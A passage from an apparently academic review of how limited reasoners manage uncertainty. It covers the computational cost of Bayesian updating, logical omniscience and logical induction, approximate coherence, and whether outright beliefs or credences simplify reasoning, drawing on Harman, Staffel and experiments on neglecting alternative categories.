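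If the 30 propositions fit into clusters of four or fewer, exact updating involves at most about 30 × 16 = 480 entries. But suppose 10,000 propositions form a square grid, each depending on the one above it and the one to its left. The tables hold at most 40,000 numbers, yet the largest cluster has about a hundred propositions and so about 10^30 combinations. According to Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2016), exact inference is feasible if both the treewidth and the number of values each variable can take stay below a fixed limit. Less is known about what makes approximation feasible.

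Other features of a problem can make inference easier. In one model of how people infer each other's goals, finding the most probable combination of goals is hard in general when someone may be pursuing many at once, but it is feasible if one combination is highly probable.

Millgram's reply to Harman relies on his claim that our beliefs usually have a convenient structure. He is surely right that most beliefs have little to do with each other. But Cooper's networks are also sparse, so sparseness isn't enough to make exact inference tractable. Networks of real beliefs also contain many loops. For example, what the newspaper prints bears on Millgram's views about East Asia and about American trade policy, and these views bear on each other. We don't know how large the resulting clusters would be.

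Harman's argument therefore succeeds against a person who updates all her credences exactly, whatever they are and whatever she learns, but not against someone who reasons about a few propositions at a time. Waltraud has only eight combinations of her three friends' plans to consider, and because she treats the plans as independent, she needs only three numbers. But reasoning in small pieces may lead her to overlook a connection, for instance that Franz and Kunz share a car.

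### Are outright beliefs easier to manage?

A defender of credences can also answer that outright beliefs are no easier to reason with. Someone with outright beliefs should presumably avoid contradicting herself, but checking whether her beliefs could all be true can mean solving the same puzzle that Cooper built into his network. If her beliefs are the puzzle's conditions, they are consistent if and only if the puzzle has a solution. Checking consistency is therefore NP-hard too.

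Millgram raises a similar objection to Harman's own theory. Harman wanted people to revise their beliefs to make them more "coherent", meaning that the beliefs should explain and support each other (not that credences should obey the axioms of probability). Millgram suggests that measuring this coherence would involve adding up the support one belief gives another through every chain of beliefs between them, where any link may fail. This is a version of the Network Reliability problem, which is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to puzzles like Cooper's. Because Harman never defined coherence exactly, Millgram concludes only that Harman's method is probably hard in principle.

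Harman can avoid the first problem. Feldman reports that Harman asked people to avoid only inconsistencies that are immediate or that they recognize. He allowed that someone who can't find the source of a contradiction may do better to keep the inconsistent beliefs and avoid drawing conclusions from the contradiction. But someone who reasons with credences can claim the same allowance and correct only the incoherence she notices. Full consistency and full coherence are both out of reach, but neither of the more modest standards obviously is.

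Outright belief still has two advantages in this comparison. First, thirty outright beliefs take thirty entries in memory however they are connected, whereas thirty credences need extra numbers wherever one depends on another. Second, a person can draw a deduction from some of her outright beliefs without consulting the rest. If she believes that the shop closes at six and that it is now seven, she can conclude that the shop has closed. If she is only 90% confident of each, how confident she should be that both are true depends on how they are related. A later section discusses the proposal that people hold outright beliefs to gain such savings.

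Harman then argues that when a method is too hard, rational people should use an easier one. Millgram thinks this step would let us excuse any mistake by anybody. Suppose John fails a maths exam because he panics when he is hungry. We could in principle build a computer model of John, including his panic, on which the exam was too hard for him. It would follow that he reasoned rationally. The objection doesn't affect what people can do, since nobody can carry out a procedure with more steps than they have time for.

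### Certainty in every logical truth

Even if a Bayesian network required little computation, coherence would still require logical omniscience, which is certainty in every truth of logic and mathematics. The network doesn't remove this requirement, because whoever fills in its probability tables must already know which combinations of values are possible.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a computer whose program we know. We might be unsure of its output because we didn't see the input, which could have depended on a coin toss. Or we might be unsure because the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, and we haven't done the calculation. We can resolve the uncertainty about the digit by thinking, whereas we have to observe how the coin landed.

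Standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematical truths. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A coherent person can't be less confident of a consequence than of what it follows from, so she must be at least as sure about the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes what logical omniscience would mean for chess. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either White can force a win, or Black can, or each can force a draw. Two ideal Bayesians would know which. If they cared only about winning, they would agree to a draw, or one of them would resign, before the first move. Logical omniscience is even further out of reach than exact updating in a large network. More time and memory wouldn't be enough, because no algorithm can decide, for every statement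 of arithmetic, whether it follows from the usual axioms.

Jackson, in *Settling the Unsettled*, a critical notice of Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts*, describes Staffel's attempt to defend the standard that credences should obey the probability axioms, despite the computation this requires. One logic student gives an unfamiliar logical truth a credence of 0.5, while another is certain of it without having worked it out. Most people would call the first student rational and the second irrational, though only the second student's credence obeys the axioms. Staffel suggests that the second student has the rational credence but doesn't hold it in a rational way, and that the reverse is true of the first. Jackson objects that this makes everyone's evidence fully support every logical truth, including those they could never work out. The distinction also offers no guidance about what the first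 student's credence should be.

The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a more modest standard in 1967. A person can know P and know that P implies Q, but not know Q because she has never put the two together. Hacking therefore asked only that her credences respect the implications she knows about. The statistician I. J. Good, who had recognized the problem by 1950, wrote of evolving probabilities, which can change through thought alone. A chess player who examines more of her opponent's replies may become more confident in her attack, although nothing on the board has changed. Einstein's calculation of Mercury's orbit raised his credence in his theory in the same way.

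These proposals permit uncertainty about mathematics, but they don't specify how uncertain to be. Someone who hasn't calculated a distant digit of π could be 99% sure that it is a 7 and still respect every implication she knows about. That seems unreasonable, since about one digit in ten is a 7 and she has no evidence that this one is special.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues try to fill this gap by treating credences as market prices. A share in a mathematical sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner's credence in a sentence is 0.7 on a given day, anyone can buy or sell shares in it for 70 cents that day. Meanwhile, a slow process of proof adds new theorems to a list.

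A trader is a rule that determines how many shares to buy and sell each day, using simple arithmetic on the prices of sentences up to and including that day. For example, a trader might calculate the price of one sentence on day 6 minus the price of another on day 7, and buy that many shares if the result is positive. If the prices were 50 and 20 cents, it would buy 0.3 of a share. Another trader might buy whichever is cheaper of a sentence and its double negation, and sell the other.

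The amounts a trader buys and sells have to vary smoothly with the prices. Suppose a sentence is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or above would make money at every price. If the trader's orders vary smoothly, there is a price between those at which it buys and those at which it sells where it does neither, and the market can settle there.

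A trader exploits the market if, given the theorems proved so far, its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks a limited sum until the sentence appears on the list of theorems, and makes 50 cents a day from then on. A trader can also profit before any individual sentence is settled. Suppose it buys ten shares in one sentence at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each. If a proof then shows that at least one of the two sentences is true, the shares it bought for $5 are worth at least $10.

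Garrabrant and colleagues define a logical inductor as a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if its computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. This criterion is weaker than the Dutch book test, which rules out any set of prices that allows a sure loss. A logical inductor's prices can be incoherent, provided that no efficient trader can profit from them without limit.

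The main theorem is that, for any proof process a computer can carry out, there is an algorithm whose credences meet this condition. The algorithm works through a list of all efficient traders, adding one each day to those it considers. It limits how much each can lose, gives less weight to those further down the list, and combines them into a single trader. Then it searches for prices at which this trader can gain almost nothing, however the open questions turn out.

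It follows that the price of each sentence converges in the long run and that the limiting prices are coherent. If a series of theorems can be generated efficiently, their prices approach $1, often long before anyone could prove them one by one. If the distant digits of π are hard to predict, the credence that a given one is a 7 approaches 10%. A version of the martingale property also holds in the long run, in that the algorithm's current credence comes close to its expected later credence.

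This result matters for limited reasoners because it shows that credences about logic can follow principled rules without omniscience, and that earlier credences can be inputs to later ones. Changing yesterday's prices may change the traders' orders, and therefore tomorrow's prices. However, the theorem doesn't show that the change on any particular day will be right. One could replace the prices on the first million days with nonsense and still have a logical inductor, because exploitation depends on what happens in the long run.

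No one can calculate in advance how long the run has to be. Suppose a formula gave, for any provable sentence and any level below $1, such as 99 cents, a day after which the sentence's price would stay above that level. We could then find out whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a day when the price was too low by the formula. If the sentence had no proof, its price would stay some distance below $1, so the second search would eventually succeed. No algorithm can decide provability in general, so no such formula exists.

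The daily calculations are enormous as well. To limit a trader's losses, the algorithm has to check every way the trader's sentences could be true or false, given the theorems so far. With 30 unsettled and unconnected sentences, that is 2^30 combinations, the same number that alarmed Harman. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and note that it has no way of choosing what to reason about.

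### Approximate coherence

Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* that a limited reasoner might still benefit from getting closer to coherence without reaching it. Some goals, such as winning a competition for a job, are worth nothing unless one fully reaches them. Others, such as learning a language, bring more benefits the closer one gets, and Staffel argues that coherence is a goal of this second kind.

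To make this precise, Staffel needs a measure of how incoherent a person is. Jackson explains that Staffel considers four ways of measuring the distance from a person's credences to the nearest coherent ones. The simplest adds up the changes the person would have to make to become coherent. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in A and 0.4 in not-A is 0.2 away from coherence on this measure, because the two credences add up to 1.2 instead of 1.

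Staffel links coherence to two purposes of credences, guiding action and representing the world. A less incoherent person faces smaller sure losses from Dutch books, and some ways of reducing incoherence are certain to make credences more accurate. She and Glauber De Bona had already argued in *Why Be (Approximately) Coherent?* (2018) that the benefits of coherence come in degrees.

The table shows the sure loss and the penalty for the person with credences of 0.8 and 0.4. The sure loss is what she loses if she buys a $100 bet on A and another on not-A at her own prices. The penalty, a common measure of inaccuracy, is the sum of the squared gaps between each credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false).

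| Credence in A | Credence in not-A | Sure loss | Penalty if A is true | Penalty if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.40 | $20 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | $10 | 0.185 | 0.985 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | $0 | 0.180 | 0.980 |
| 0.65 | 0.40 | $5 | 0.283 | 0.783 |

If she lowers both credences equally, from the first row towards the third, she improves in every column, even if she stops partway and whether or not A is true. In the last row, she lowers only her credence in A. This brings her much closer to coherence, reducing her sure loss from $20 to $5, but makes her less accurate if A is true. If her evidence for A was good and her mistake was about not-A, she has changed the wrong credence.

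A partial step towards coherence is therefore not always an improvement, even though some partial steps are. With two propositions the safe direction is easy to see. With many it isn't, because even finding out whether a set of credences is coherent is at least as hard as checking beliefs for consistency. (Give every belief a credence of 1, and the credences are coherent if and only if the beliefs could all be true.)

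A limited reasoner will usually have to make local repairs to its credences, and these can create inconsistencies elsewhere. Suppose a doctor has credences of 0.5 that an illness is viral, 0.3 that it is bacterial and 0.2 that it is neither, and she assumes it can't be both. But her credence that it is viral or bacterial is only 0.6. If she notices the mismatch and lowers "viral" to 0.3, her credences in "viral" and "bacterial" correctly add up to 0.6, but her credences in all three possibilities now add up to 0.8 instead of 1.

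Staffel accepts that her theory can't be used to work out how a particular person should change their credences. It is meant for evaluating thinkers from outside, and she regards advice on how to improve as largely a matter for psychology and teaching. Jackson finds this disappointing in a theory for non-ideal thinkers. She thinks philosophers could look for norms that guide a person's reasoning, just as they ask how people should act without first studying how to teach children to be good.

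## Outright belief as a way to simplify reasoning with uncertainty

Harman concluded that people mostly believe things outright, because exact updating would take too much computation. Many philosophers now hold a milder view, that people also have degrees of belief but need outright beliefs to keep their reasoning manageable. They offer this as an answer to Richard Jeffrey, who asked in 1970 what the ordinary notion of belief could add once we have degrees of belief.

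Huang (2022), in *A Normative Comparison of Threshold Views Through Computer Simulations*, quotes Richard Holton's warning that a "huge mass of uncertainty" threatens to overwhelm people who use credences. They would have to keep track of the propositions they don't believe, each with its credence, instead of discarding them, and would need complicated methods to calculate with them. Holton goes further than most in thinking that graded beliefs reduce to outright ones. Jonathan Weisberg's *Belief In Psyontology* (2020) draws on cognitive psychology to argue that both kinds of belief exist and neither is more fundamental.

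### The argument from limits

The argument for having both has five premises:

1. A person who reasons only with credences has to consider every relevant possibility to which she gives a credence above zero.
2. In most ordinary decisions there are far too many of these for a limited person to consider.
3. To reduce their number, she has to treat some propositions as true although she isn't certain of them.
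4. She can't always reason first about which propositions to treat in this way, so she needs automatic dispositions to do it.
5. To have such a disposition towards a proposition is to believe it outright.

It follows that limited people need outright beliefs as well as credences.

In *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, Ross and Schroeder (2011) illustrate the first three premises with Renzo, who has twenty minutes to return a DVD. The express train costs $3 and will get him to the shop on time. The Broadway train costs $2 but has a 50% chance of skipping his stop, in which case he will also pay a $5 fine. On average the Broadway train would cost him 0.5 × $2 + 0.5 × $7 = $4.50, so he takes the express.

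Renzo uses a credence of 0.5 about the Broadway train, but he treats almost everything else he relies on as true. He isn't certain that the fare is still $2, that the trains are running on time or that nobody will rob him on the way. If he worked out what would happen if any of these were false, the shop would close before he chose a train. Leonard Savage had already accepted that anyone who applies decision theory must treat some uncertain consequences as certain.

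Outright belief can greatly reduce the number of possibilities a person has to consider. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, but someone who takes seven of the answers for granted has only eight combinations left.

Premise 4 rests on a regress argument. Suppose Renzo always considered whether it was safe to ignore a possibility before he ignored it. If he took anything uncertain for granted while considering this, he would first have to consider whether that was safe, and so on. The regress would stop only if he at some point reasoned without ignoring anything, and that would be as unmanageable as the problem he started with.

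These dispositions must also give way when a mistake would have serious consequences. In another of Ross and Schroeder's examples, Hannah tells Sarah that the sandwich on the right of the fridge is almond butter and the one on the left peanut butter. When a friend with no allergies asks for almond butter, Sarah hands her the one on the right. But if her nephew, who has a fatal peanut allergy, asks for a sandwich, she gives him the tuna one in the middle, which she can recognize by sight. Her evidence about the sandwich on the right is the same in both cases, but she stops relying on what Hannah said when a mistake could kill her nephew.

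Premise 3 is weaker than it looks, because there are other ways to reduce the number of possibilities. The doctor who recalled ten similar patients considered only ten cases, but she didn't treat it as true that her new patient was or wasn't infected. Someone who samples possibilities this way ignores most of them without ruling any out. Renzo's reasoning still seems to involve taking things for granted, so the argument may describe what people often do even if it doesn't prove they have to.

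### A match in one of three cities

Staffel's *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?* (2019) gives an example simple enough to calculate in full. You want to know how likely it is to rain during a tennis match, but you can't remember where the match is.

| Venue | Credence that the match is there | Credence in rain if it is there | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.48 | 0.7 | 0.336 |
| Boston | 0.48 | 0.9 | 0.432 |
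| Los Angeles | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.004 |

Your credence in rain should be the sum of the products, 0.772. If you take it for granted that the match is in New York or Boston, you rescale your credence in each city from 0.48 to 0.5 so that the two add up to 1. Your credence in rain is then just the average of 0.7 and 0.9, which is 0.8.

You have replaced three multiplications and a sum with a simple average, which introduces an error of 0.028. This will rarely matter if you only care about the rain. Suppose a rain cover costs $78 and would save you $100 if it rained. You would buy it with a credence of 0.8 but not with 0.772, and buying it by mistake costs you only 80 cents on average. The shortcut is more dangerous when your decision depends on the venue itself. Suppose you are about to spend $5,000 on a trip that will be useless if the match is in Los Angeles. By ignoring that possibility, you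 overlook an average loss of $200.

### Staffel's puzzle

Rescaling two numbers was easy, but ruling out Los Angeles should affect every credence that depends on the venue. Suppose your cousin lives there and has a 90% chance of coming to the match if it is in Los Angeles, but only a 5% chance if it is in New York or Boston. Your credence that she will come should be 0.96 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.084. Once you take it for granted that the match is in New York or Boston, your credence should fall to 0.05. Your credences about whether she will need a hotel and whether you will have dinner with her should change too.

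John Harsanyi and, later, Roger Clarke proposed that people adjust their other credences in exactly this way. Staffel calls the procedure pseudo-conditionalization. It uses the same arithmetic as conditionalization, but you haven't learned that the match isn't in Los Angeles. You have only set aside the possibility that it is, and you can bring that possibility back when the context changes. The procedure is attractive because your credences stay coherent and keep their proportions.

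If outright beliefs exist to spare us difficult calculations, having to conditionalize each time we start or stop relying on one seems to cancel the benefit. Conditionalization is NP-hard in general, and Staffel cites experiments in which people only approximate it. For example, they tend to change their minds too little in response to evidence, and their conditional credences shift when they should stay fixed.

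Defenders of pseudo-conditionalization could say that people rarely change what they take for granted, and so rarely face this difficulty. Staffel replies that much of the view's appeal comes from the observation that people often make such changes. She also considers the suggestion that automatic processes do the calculation, leaving only the simplified problem for conscious thought. But people in the experiments could use automatic processes too, and they still only approximated the right answers. Besides, most everyday reasoning is automatic, so it needs simplifying as much as conscious reasoning does.

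She also doesn't think pseudo-conditionalization works as an ideal that people fall short of. She compares it to a university that provides bicycles so that students can cross the campus faster, then defeats their purpose by forbidding students to ride faster than walking pace. She argues that a norm for outright beliefs can't be correct if following it would prevent those beliefs from simplifying our reasoning.

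That is convincing if the norm is a procedure to follow, but less so if it is a standard for judging results, a distinction that also mattered for Bayes' rule earlier. The university could measure how much longer each student's route was than the shortest one without asking anyone to calculate the shortest route before setting off. Likewise, we could use pseudo-conditionalization to measure how much accuracy a shortcut loses, even if nobody should try to pseudo-conditionalize.

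### Incoherence as the price of a shortcut

Staffel's solution is that people don't pseudo-conditionalize. They must use something simpler, which she expects to leave their credences somewhat incoherent. The table applies some of her figures to a case where you are wondering whether a bakery is open and whether it has any bread left. You start with a credence of 0.96 that it is open, then take this for granted and either rescale your other credences or leave them as they were.

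| Proposition | Nothing taken for granted | "Open" taken for granted, rescaled | "Open" taken for granted, not rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, with bread | 0.86 | 0.896 | 0.86 |
| Open, no bread | 0.10 | 0.104 | 0.10 |
| Closed, with bread | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed, no bread | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Open | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |
| There is bread | 0.87 | 0.896 | 0.87 |

In the last column, your credences in the four combinations add up to 0.96. If you sold bets at prices matching those credences, someone could buy a $100 bet on each combination, paying you $96 in all, and collect $100 whatever happened. Skipping the rescaling saves you work but exposes you to this sure loss of $4.

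Coherent credences can still leave out a significant risk, however. If you rounded every credence above 0.85 up to 1 and every credence below 0.15 down to 0, you would be certain that the bakery was open and had bread. Your credences would be coherent, but you would have ignored a 14% chance of going home without bread.

Skipping the rescaling can even help. If you ignore Los Angeles but leave your credences in New York and Boston at 0.48, you get 0.768 for rain, which is closer to 0.772 than the rescaled answer of 0.8. But you also get 0.192 for no rain, so your two answers add up to 0.96 instead of 1.

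Staffel suggests that such incoherence may come from the way memory works. She cites Weisberg's view that people don't store their confidence in a fact but construct it when they recall the fact. If you are asked for the capital of Iceland, your confidence in "Reykjavik" depends partly on how easily the name comes to mind. Suppose there are five possible venues, and if you thought of them all you would give one 50%, two 20% each and two 5% each. If the two least likely venues don't come to mind and you judge each of the others separately, your credences will add up to only 90%.

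She considers this drawback acceptable. When people take only highly probable claims for granted, their other credences need only small corrections, so leaving those corrections out does little harm. And when an unlikely outcome would be disastrous, as when deciding whether to buy travel insurance, people tend to start considering it again.

This reassurance works best for one assumption at a time. Someone who takes ten independent propositions for granted, each with a credence of 0.96, ignores a chance of about one in three that at least one of them is false. Renzo took at least ten things for granted, and his reasoning was safe only because most of them had probabilities much closer to 1.

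### Beliefs about what depends on what

Kinney (2025), in *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning*, agrees with Staffel that her version of pseudo-conditionalization is as intractable as exact updating. He proposes a different version that relies on outright beliefs about which propositions probabilistically influence which others, and he claims that this version is computationally tractable.

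For example, the robot that saw an open window could update easily because it took for granted that the window was relevant to whether people were out only through what it indicated about the weather. This outright belief limits how many credences the robot has to compare at once, without settling any of them. Similarly, if you take for granted that the price of tickets has nothing to do with the venue, you can rule out Los Angeles without changing your credences about the price.

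If Kinney is right, pseudo-conditionalization needn't take much computation, and the puzzle disappears. But Cooper's networks showed that believing most things are unconnected isn't enough to make updating easy. The connections must also form a convenient pattern, and the beliefs about them must be roughly true. A model of this kind can show how outright beliefs might simplify reasoning with credences, but whether people hold the beliefs it requires is a question for psychology.

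### Do credences simplify reasoning too?

Critics of the argument from limits deny that outright belief is what simplifies reasoning. Weng Hong Tang's *Belief and cognitive limitations* (2015) argues, mainly against Ross and Schroeder, that outright beliefs, as they and others understand them, don't solve the problem of limited agents. On Tang's account, someone can believe a proposition without being disposed to treat it as true. According to Staffel, Tang identifies outright beliefs with high probability estimates that people round up to 1. Wimmer's *Belief does not entail a reasoning disposition* (2021) also claims there are counterexamples to the link between believing something and being disposed to rely on it.

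Even if the link holds, the argument doesn't explain how people select which possibilities to ignore. Someone who takes it for granted that the match is on the east coast has an easier calculation, but something had to lead her to ignore Los Angeles rather than Boston. Staffel points out that she can't make this choice by calculating expected utilities, because that would use up the effort she was trying to save. Saying that people are disposed to ignore the right possibilities doesn't explain how they do it.

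Dinges (2021), in *Beliefs don't simplify our reasoning, credences do*, argues that credences simplify reasoning at least as well as outright beliefs do. He thinks a person with a high credence in something is disposed to treat it as true, even if she isn't certain of it. In the tennis example, you ignore the possibility that the match is in Los Angeles because it is improbable, but you probably wouldn't assert that the match isn't there. If an outright belief is something like an inner assertion, you seem to have simplified the problem without one.

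Dinges also argues that what people ignore depends on the stakes in a way that outright belief, as usually understood, does not. His evidence is that we ignore the possibility of rain when planning a picnic in Palo Alto, but a bride travelling to her wedding there in a delicate dress would not, even with the same forecast.

Defenders of outright belief have answers to both cases. People do say "my ticket will lose" before a lottery draw, so perhaps they believe it, though on reflection there is something wrong with saying it. Similarly, you might believe that the match isn't in Los Angeles, whether or not you should. Perhaps the bride could ignore the chance of rain but ought not to, because with so much at stake she doesn't know that the day will be dry.

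A more general reply is that a disposition to treat something as true can't be what simplifies reasoning. A lawyer might believe her client is guilty but assume in court that he is innocent. If believing something disposes a person to treat it as true, she is disposed to treat his guilt as true. Yet she leaves his guilt out when preparing her case. Her reasoning is simpler because she temporarily represents his innocence as true. A credence of 0.9 in his innocence doesn't represent it as true, since it leaves open a 10% chance of guilt. So credences short of certainty don't simplify reasoning, although someone can simplify her reasoning by rounding a credence of 0.9 up to 1.

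This reply separates having a high credence from ruling something out. But it allows the lawyer's assumption to simplify her reasoning just as a belief would, so it doesn't show that limited people need beliefs in particular. The regress in premise 4 does show that they need some automatic way of ruling things out, because they couldn't deliberately choose every assumption they make. We can describe this process either as forming outright beliefs or as rounding credences up to 1. Whether credences do work in inference depends less on which description we choose than on whether the size of the credence affects the rounding.

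### Do credences decide what people take for granted?

Taking for granted that the venue is New York or Boston removes only one venue from the calculation, which still depends on your other credences. If you came to think Boston twice as likely as New York, your credence in rain should rise from 0.8 to about 0.83. If you learned that Boston was having a dry week, your credence in rain should fall. These credences pass the first two tests for inferential work. So if limited people reason as Staffel describes, they still reason with credences, though with fewer than an ideal Bayesian would use.

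Your credence in Los Angeles is a harder case, because you leave it out of the sum. Suppose you ignore any venue with a credence below 0.1 and always consider New York and Boston equally likely. If x is your credence in Los Angeles, your credence in rain should be 0.8 − 0.7x. Instead, it stays at 0.8 until x reaches 0.1, then drops to 0.73 and follows the formula from there. Your credence in Los Angeles therefore affects your conclusion in the right direction. Changes below the threshold have no effect and a small change across it has too much, but the error in your credence in rain is never more than 0.07.

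In *Belief*, Weatherson (2024) illustrates this difference with two baseball fans, Sully and Mack. Each can choose between a free bet that pays $50 if the Boston Red Sox win this year's World Series and one that pays $60 if this year's winner is the same team as in 2004. Sully takes it for granted that the Red Sox won in 2004, so he sees at once that the $60 bet can't do worse, and chooses it. Mack wonders whether they won in 2005 instead, decides that 2004 is very likely, and chooses the same bet. Weatherson insists that the two fans reason in very different ways, and that neither way approximates the other.

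Suppose the only other team that could have won in 2004 has no chance this year. Mack should prefer the $60 bet only if his credence that the Red Sox won in 2004 is above 5/6. If his credence fell from 0.95 to 0.8, he should switch to the other bet. Sully could become a little less sure without changing his mind or even noticing that his confidence mattered. But if he became so unsure that he stopped taking the Red Sox's 2004 win for granted, he would have to reason as Mack does and might choose differently.

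When little is at stake, a possibility's improbability is a good reason to leave it out. If Sully leaves a possibility out because he thinks it improbable, his credence plays a part in the reasoning itself, though one could object that it only controls which reasoning he does. Its part is coarse, because credences of 0.96 and 0.99 may both lead him to take the same thing for granted, and after that the difference between them has no effect.

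Someone who simplifies her reasoning by ignoring an unlikely possibility may still need her credence in it when the stakes change. Suppose she has been ignoring the possibility that an event is in Los Angeles, and then learns that she will lose $5,000 if she has the venue wrong. A credence of 0.04 in Los Angeles is a good reason to telephone and check, but a credence of 0.0001 is not, because the average loss would be 50 cents. If she would telephone in both cases, she is responding only to the size of the stake. To respond to the credence as well, she must either have kept it while she was ignoring Los Angeles or be able to reconstruct something close to it.

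A simple rule for turning credences into beliefs may not work well across tasks. Huang simulated agents that used several such rules to make decisions under time pressure. Some kept credences in every possibility, others only in the four most probable, and some changed what they believed according to the stakes. How the rules compared depended on the difficulty of the task and on the stakes. Huang concludes that a rule flexible enough to do well everywhere would probably be too complicated to save much effort. This result suggests that deciding what to rule out raises a problem similar to Staffel's puzzle about how to adjust the remaining credences once something has been ruled out.

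People may therefore rely on something easier to compute than a credence. Staffel notes that they start to doubt what they took for granted when a possible error becomes salient, and salience often doesn't match probability. If a friend mentions Los Angeles, you may start to consider it as a venue even though you think it no more likely than before. An experimenter could test whether salience or probability matters by mentioning every venue equally often, varying only how probable each one is, and seeing which venues people leave out.

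You may have ignored Los Angeles because you thought the match was unlikely to be there, or because the city never crossed your mind. If it never crossed your mind, and you explain afterwards that there was only a 4% chance of the match being there, you formed that credence too late for it to have affected your reasoning.

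## Degrees of belief and beliefs about probabilities

Someone who works out the chance of rain at the tennis match with pencil and paper may be reasoning from outright beliefs about probabilities, even if she seems to be reasoning with degrees of belief. She writes down 0.48 for New York, multiplies it by 0.7, does the same for the other two cities and adds up the products. She may take each line of her working to be true, such as "the match is 48% likely to be in New York", and conclude by arithmetic that rain is about 77% likely, much as she would add up a restaurant bill. If so, her degrees of belief may play no part in the calculation.

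The number in a credence of 0.7 in rain measures a person's confidence, while the number in a belief that rain is 70% likely is part of what she believes. A person's confidence in an event can differ from the probability she believes it has. For example, a gambler may know that red covers 18 of the 37 numbers on every spin of a roulette wheel, and say so if asked, but still become more confident of red after a run of black.

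The four tests for inferential work don't separate degrees of belief from beliefs about probabilities. If the woman with the pencil changed 0.48 to 0.3 and adjusted the other cities to match, her answer would change as it should, and she could use the same figures to decide whether to book a flight. Her belief about the probability therefore passes the tests. To show that her credence did any work, we would have to change her confidence without changing the figures. Something like this happens if the gambler raises his stake after six blacks, because his confidence has changed what he does while his belief about the chance of red has stayed the same.

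### Ballarini's argument

Cristina Ballarini, a philosopher at Texas Tech University, argues in the journal *Noûs* that credences take no part in active reasoning, meaning reasoning that a person carries out deliberately. This is a narrower claim than Harman's, because credences could still have a role in automatic processes. Her argument can be set out in four steps:

1. When people reason deliberately about several possibilities, and recognize that any of them might be true, they tend to draw further conclusions from only one at a time.
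2. If they were reasoning with credences, the other possibilities would affect those conclusions too.
3. A model in which people reason with beliefs about probabilities explains the pattern better.
4. So people use beliefs about probabilities, and not credences, when they reason deliberately.

The first step is an experimental finding, which Ballarini calls neglecting alternatives. The second is an assumption the argument needs for the finding to count against credences. The third is plausible because a belief about a probability can come to mind by itself. A patient can think "it's probably a cold" and go on to consider how long colds last, without thinking about flu. But her credences divide her confidence between cold and flu, so a process that used all of them would have to consider both.

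### Predictions about a child's drawing

Much of the evidence for the first step comes from the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross, who began publishing on the question in 1994. They show people a set of coloured shapes that several children have supposedly drawn on a computer. In one set, from *Reasoning with uncertain categories* by Murphy, Chen and Ross, Federico has drawn seven squares, Cyrus has drawn four, and the other two children have drawn none. Participants hear that there is a new square, then say which child they think drew it, how likely that is, and what colour they expect the square to be.

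Four of Federico's seven squares are one colour and three are another, but adding Cyrus's squares makes the second colour more common overall. Someone who considers only Federico will predict the first colour, and someone who considers both children will predict the second. Murphy and Ross's *Uncertainty in Category-Based Induction* explains why it helps to be able to classify single answers this way. Earlier studies inferred that people ignored the less likely category because changing that category had no effect, but an insensitive experiment can also produce no effect.

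Participants typically put the probability that Federico drew the square at about 65%, close to the correct 7/11 (64%). But in one experiment only 30% of their predictions took Cyrus into account. Of the 47 participants, 22 consistently considered only the more likely child, and seven consistently considered both. Most people thought there was about a one in three chance that Federico hadn't drawn the square, but predicted its colour as if he certainly had.

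The proportion of predictions that took both Federico and Cyrus into account rose sharply, to 87%, when Murphy and Ross asked people to write down a probability for each of the four children. Murphy and colleagues repeated the comparison with 48 people, randomly assigned to rate either only the most likely child or all four. The proportion was 34% in the first group and 69% in the second. Both groups gave the most likely child almost the same probability on average (70% and 68%), so they were about equally uncertain but used their uncertainty differently.

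Across five experiments, about a quarter of the participants consistently used both categories. Murphy and colleagues concluded that people do better when they have several categories in working memory while making a prediction, and that understanding the principle of weighing the categories makes little difference.

### Two kinds of snail

In *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs*, Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2015) looked for the same neglect in reasoning about causes. In one problem, a lake had a 65% chance of containing Juga snails and a 35% chance of containing Scuta snails. Participants were told whether each kind of snail "occasionally" or "usually" comes with a growth of bacteria, and they estimated how likely the lake was to have the bacteria. One group saw only these words, while another also saw figures, "about 20% of the time" for "occasionally" and "about 80% of the time" for "usually".

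Suppose a snail is 65% likely to be a Juga and 35% likely to be a Scuta. Juga snails occasionally come with bacteria (20%), and Scuta snails usually do (80%). The weighted sum is 0.65 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.41, so the probability of bacteria is 41%. Someone who thinks only about the likelier Juga snails will answer 20%. The table gives both calculations and people's average answers, which come from this problem and two others of the same form.

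| Bacteria with Juga / with Scuta | Full weighted sum | Juga only | Average answer, words only | Average answer, words and figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasionally / occasionally | 20% | 20% | 66% | 34% |
| Usually / occasionally | 59% | 80% | 71% | 65% |
| Occasionally / usually | 41% | 20% | 61% | 48% |

People who saw only words should have given a higher answer in the third row than in the first. Their average was slightly lower in the third row, though the difference could be due to chance. Those who also saw figures did give a higher answer, 48% in the third row against 34% in the first. Johnson and colleagues suggest that complete figures let people treat the question as a maths problem, without relying on their intuitive beliefs.

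The words-only result is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks. Changing "occasionally" to "usually" for the Juga snails, which should matter most, raised the average answer by only about 5 points. The same change for the Scuta snails should have added about 3 points if people had given them their proper weight, and an effect that small would be easy to miss because individual answers varied so widely. Johnson and colleagues also compared each person's answers with what that person's own ratings implied, and found substantial neglect.

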